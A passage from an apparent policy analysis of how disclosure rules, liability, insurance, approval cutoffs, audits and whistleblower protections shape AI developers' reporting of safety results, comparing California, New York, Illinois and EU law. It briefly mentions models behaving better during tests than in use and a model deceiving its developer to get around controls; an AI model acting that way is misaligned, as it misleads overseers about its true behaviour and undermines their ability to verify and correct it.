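A diagnostic report moves the chance that the patient is type 1 to 60% or 40%. If the physician considers only the first two treatments, her results average 6, while the best treatment in hindsight averages 8. Adding the experimental treatment raises her average to 6.5 and the hindsight average to 10. Her payoff is her average minus *K* times the gap between the two averages, so she gets 6 − 2*K* from the shorter list and 6.5 − 3.5*K* from the longer one. If *K* is above 1/3, she leaves the experimental treatment off the list, although it would help her patients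 on average.

Scrutiny changes which treatments the physician puts on her list, but not which one she picks from a given list. An AI developer might likewise avoid formally considering an untried safety method, because a record of rejecting it would look bad after an accident it could have prevented. Cheung and Wang suggest that company managers may explore widely but keep rejected experiments off the formal record. A disclosure law that applied only to formal assessments could encourage AI companies to do the same.

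Protecting people from scrutiny has drawbacks too. In Cheung and Wang's medical application, blanket immunity weakens a physician's incentive to order defensive tests. Immunity for one approved treatment makes that treatment more attractive, so physicians may use it too often. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a comparable protection for AI developers. Private bodies would certify models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in some injury lawsuits. Developers might then adopt whatever safeguards the certifiers recognised and neglect better ones.

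### Paying for harm

A developer that must compensate victims has a larger stake in what its systems really do, as do managers who receive part of their pay years later in shares whose value depends on the outcome. In the model, both arrangements raise α, the weight on the true outcome, and a developer with α = 1 chooses the first-best project.

That result assumes that the developer takes all the harm into account. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, the company would pay no more if the harm were ten times greater. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

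Raising α has a different effect from raising the most a developer can lose, as the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a bolder project shows. The bolder project yields 5, or −96 in a disaster, so its average is better only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. The table gives the highest chance of disaster at which a developer would secretly switch to the bolder project, with *q1* = 1/3. Outsiders always judge the developer by the full harm.

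| | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stops at 10, developer can hide evidence | 12.5% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Loss stops at 10, developer must disclose | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Developer bears the whole loss and can hide evidence | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Developer bears the whole loss and must disclose | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When the developer's loss is capped at 10, raising α cannot bring the limit below 6.7%. If the developer must also disclose its evidence, a higher α makes matters worse, because the developer gives less weight to outsiders, who fear the full harm, and more to its own small loss. Deferred pay in company shares is therefore a sensible remedy for harms the company can afford to pay for, but for catastrophes it could weaken the restraint that disclosure provides.

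Compulsory insurance can ensure that victims receive more than the company owns, but it makes the developer more careful only if the premium reflects the danger. If an insurer covers losses up to 30 and charges exactly the expected cost, then with α = 0.25 and no duty to disclose, the limit falls from 12.5% to 5.6%. An insurer that cannot see which project the developer chose would have to charge the same for both, giving the developer even less reason to avoid the bolder one. Insurers would therefore need nearly the same access as auditors, and even then losses from the worst disasters might exceed what they could cover.

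### Permission to release

Under an approval rule, the developer cannot go ahead until an outsider accepts its evidence. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies a decision-maker who must choose one of several projects. An adviser knows how much each project is worth to both of them and has its own favourite. The adviser can understate a project's value to the decision-maker by hiding evidence but cannot overstate it, a condition called "no overselling".

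If the adviser could claim anything, the decision-maker could only fix a list of projects and let the adviser choose from it. Under the no-overselling condition, with two projects, the best rule is a cutoff. One project is always available, and the other becomes available if the adviser proves that its value reaches some minimum. The adviser then picks the available project it prefers. It has no reason to understate a project's value, because that could only reduce its options.

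Suppose a regulator will let a developer release one of two new systems. Each system's value to the public is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer's preferences are unrelated to that value. The best cutoff is the average value, 50. With this cutoff, the public gets 56 on average, compared with 50 if the developer chooses freely and 67 if the regulator knows both values. A cutoff of 30 or 70 would give 55.

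The best cutoff depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree. If values and preferences follow a bell curve, the best cutoff is about a third of a standard deviation below the average value when their correlation is 0.5, and about a third above it when the correlation is −0.5. A regulator should therefore demand more proof from a developer that profits from the same abilities that endanger the public. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that a cutoff rule is best when there are two projects, but only conjecture that it is best when there are more.

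AI developers can violate the no-overselling condition by reporting only the best of several scores. They can also violate it unintentionally if their models behave better during tests than in use. If every developer inflated its results by 20 points, the regulator could correct for this by raising the cutoff from 50 to 70. But if only some did, the higher cutoff would also block honest developers whose systems scored between 50 and 70. An approval rule therefore needs reliable tests even more than a disclosure rule does.

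An approval requirement can also leave a gamble attractive. If a system must be worth at least 5 to win approval, one that is certain to be worth 4 always fails, while a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 6 passes half the time. The failures do less harm because the regulator keeps them off the market. However, a rule about release does not stop a system from causing harm inside the company before the developer applies.

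### What the laws require

As of December 2026, the rules for frontier developers rely mainly on disclosure. California's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* let a developer release a model on the same day it publishes its safety report, without waiting for permission. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

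The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply with them. The table covers the main duties of large developers, which California and Illinois define as frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended law uses the same revenue threshold.

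| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| What to report | Safety framework; summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results; critical incidents within 15 days | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; incidents within 72 hours | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a yearly audit | Safety framework; a detailed report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
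| To whom | The public; state emergency office for incidents and internal use | The public; the state for incidents | The public; state emergency agency for incidents and internal use; attorney general for incidents | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| What to redact | Trade secrets and security matters, with an explanation | Sensitive details, with an explanation | As in California, but the auditor sees the full text | Sensitive details in the public summary |
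| Who checks | The attorney general, who can sue | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | An independent auditor and the attorney general | The AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty for silence or a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

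None of the state laws in the table imposes the model's duty to disclose every finding. California requires summaries of the assessments a developer carried out under its own safety framework. The developer must follow that framework, so a promise in it to run a test is legally binding. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can drop a test whose result it expects to dislike. The law requires some testing, which partly answers Polinsky and Shavell, but leaves much of the choice of tests to the developer.

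The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Three of California's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July probably falls outside the first three, since nobody has reported injuries or losses near $1 billion. California's 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves slightly less room to delay.

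According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the final text of New York's law keeps the 72-hour limit but drops the requirement that developers publish safety plans before releasing models. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* adds that developers must explain their redactions and keep the full records for five years. California and Illinois also require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could learn what a developer had removed, though perhaps long after the information would have been most useful.

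### Who verifies the reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. This combined public reporting, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators. California adopted most of this but did not require outside evaluation, which would do most to verify a developer's claims. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and report how far they were involved, but it can comply by reporting that no evaluator took part. The law also gives outside evaluators no protection of their own.

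From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this requirement a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid it to take copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

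The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether a model is safe. An auditor who finds that the developer left out the results of a required assessment should report the omission, which addresses the main problem with silence. The audit won't help with tests that the framework never required. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a register of AI auditors, which might make careless auditors easier to notice but would not by itself make anyone hire an auditor.

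In the EU, verification depends more on the regulator and less on the public. A developer that follows the code gives the AI Office its full model report by the time it releases the model, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power is the closest thing to a veto in the table, although the Commission would normally use it after release.

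### What silence would cost

In the model, a developer that hides a result *x* gains (1 − α)(*x̂* − *x*), so it discloses only if the expected penalty exceeds that amount. Suppose a company is about to raise $10 billion, and publishing a bad test result would reduce that sum by 1%. If the company would keep the money even if someone discovered the result later, it gains $100 million by staying silent. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be $1 billion to remove that gain.

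The state penalties are far below that. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the new stakes "modest". A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU.

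California's ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large ones. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. Victims can still sue under other laws, but the disclosure laws hardly raise α because they add little to what a developer would have to pay for harm.

These laws can still be useful despite their small fines, because a developer caught breaking one may lose customers and face lawsuits that cost far more than the fine. A standard list of required contents also makes omissions easier to notice. If every large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, readers know that a developer that publishes no summary has either skipped an assessment or broken the law, so the silence belief falls.

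The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 carries no legal penalty. A company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation, and only if outsiders found out.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know about a result that no auditor thought to ask for. California bars frontier developers from punishing or contractually silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the disclosure law. In court, an employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Illinois General Assembly's bill includes similar protection against retaliation.

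The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a hidden result would have to rely on general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. This law may also leave an employee unprotected if they know that the company hid an embarrassing result, but the result does not indicate catastrophic danger and the company was not required to publish it.

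A protected whistleblower can rarely act as the model's challenger, because California exempts whistleblower reports from its public records law. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary each year. Outsiders will therefore rarely learn which developer a report concerned. The reports can restrain a developer if officials investigate and act on them, but not by making the public think worse of its silence.

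Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors, except any who are accused, at least every quarter. Directors who receive such a report will find it harder to claim later that they did not know about the danger.
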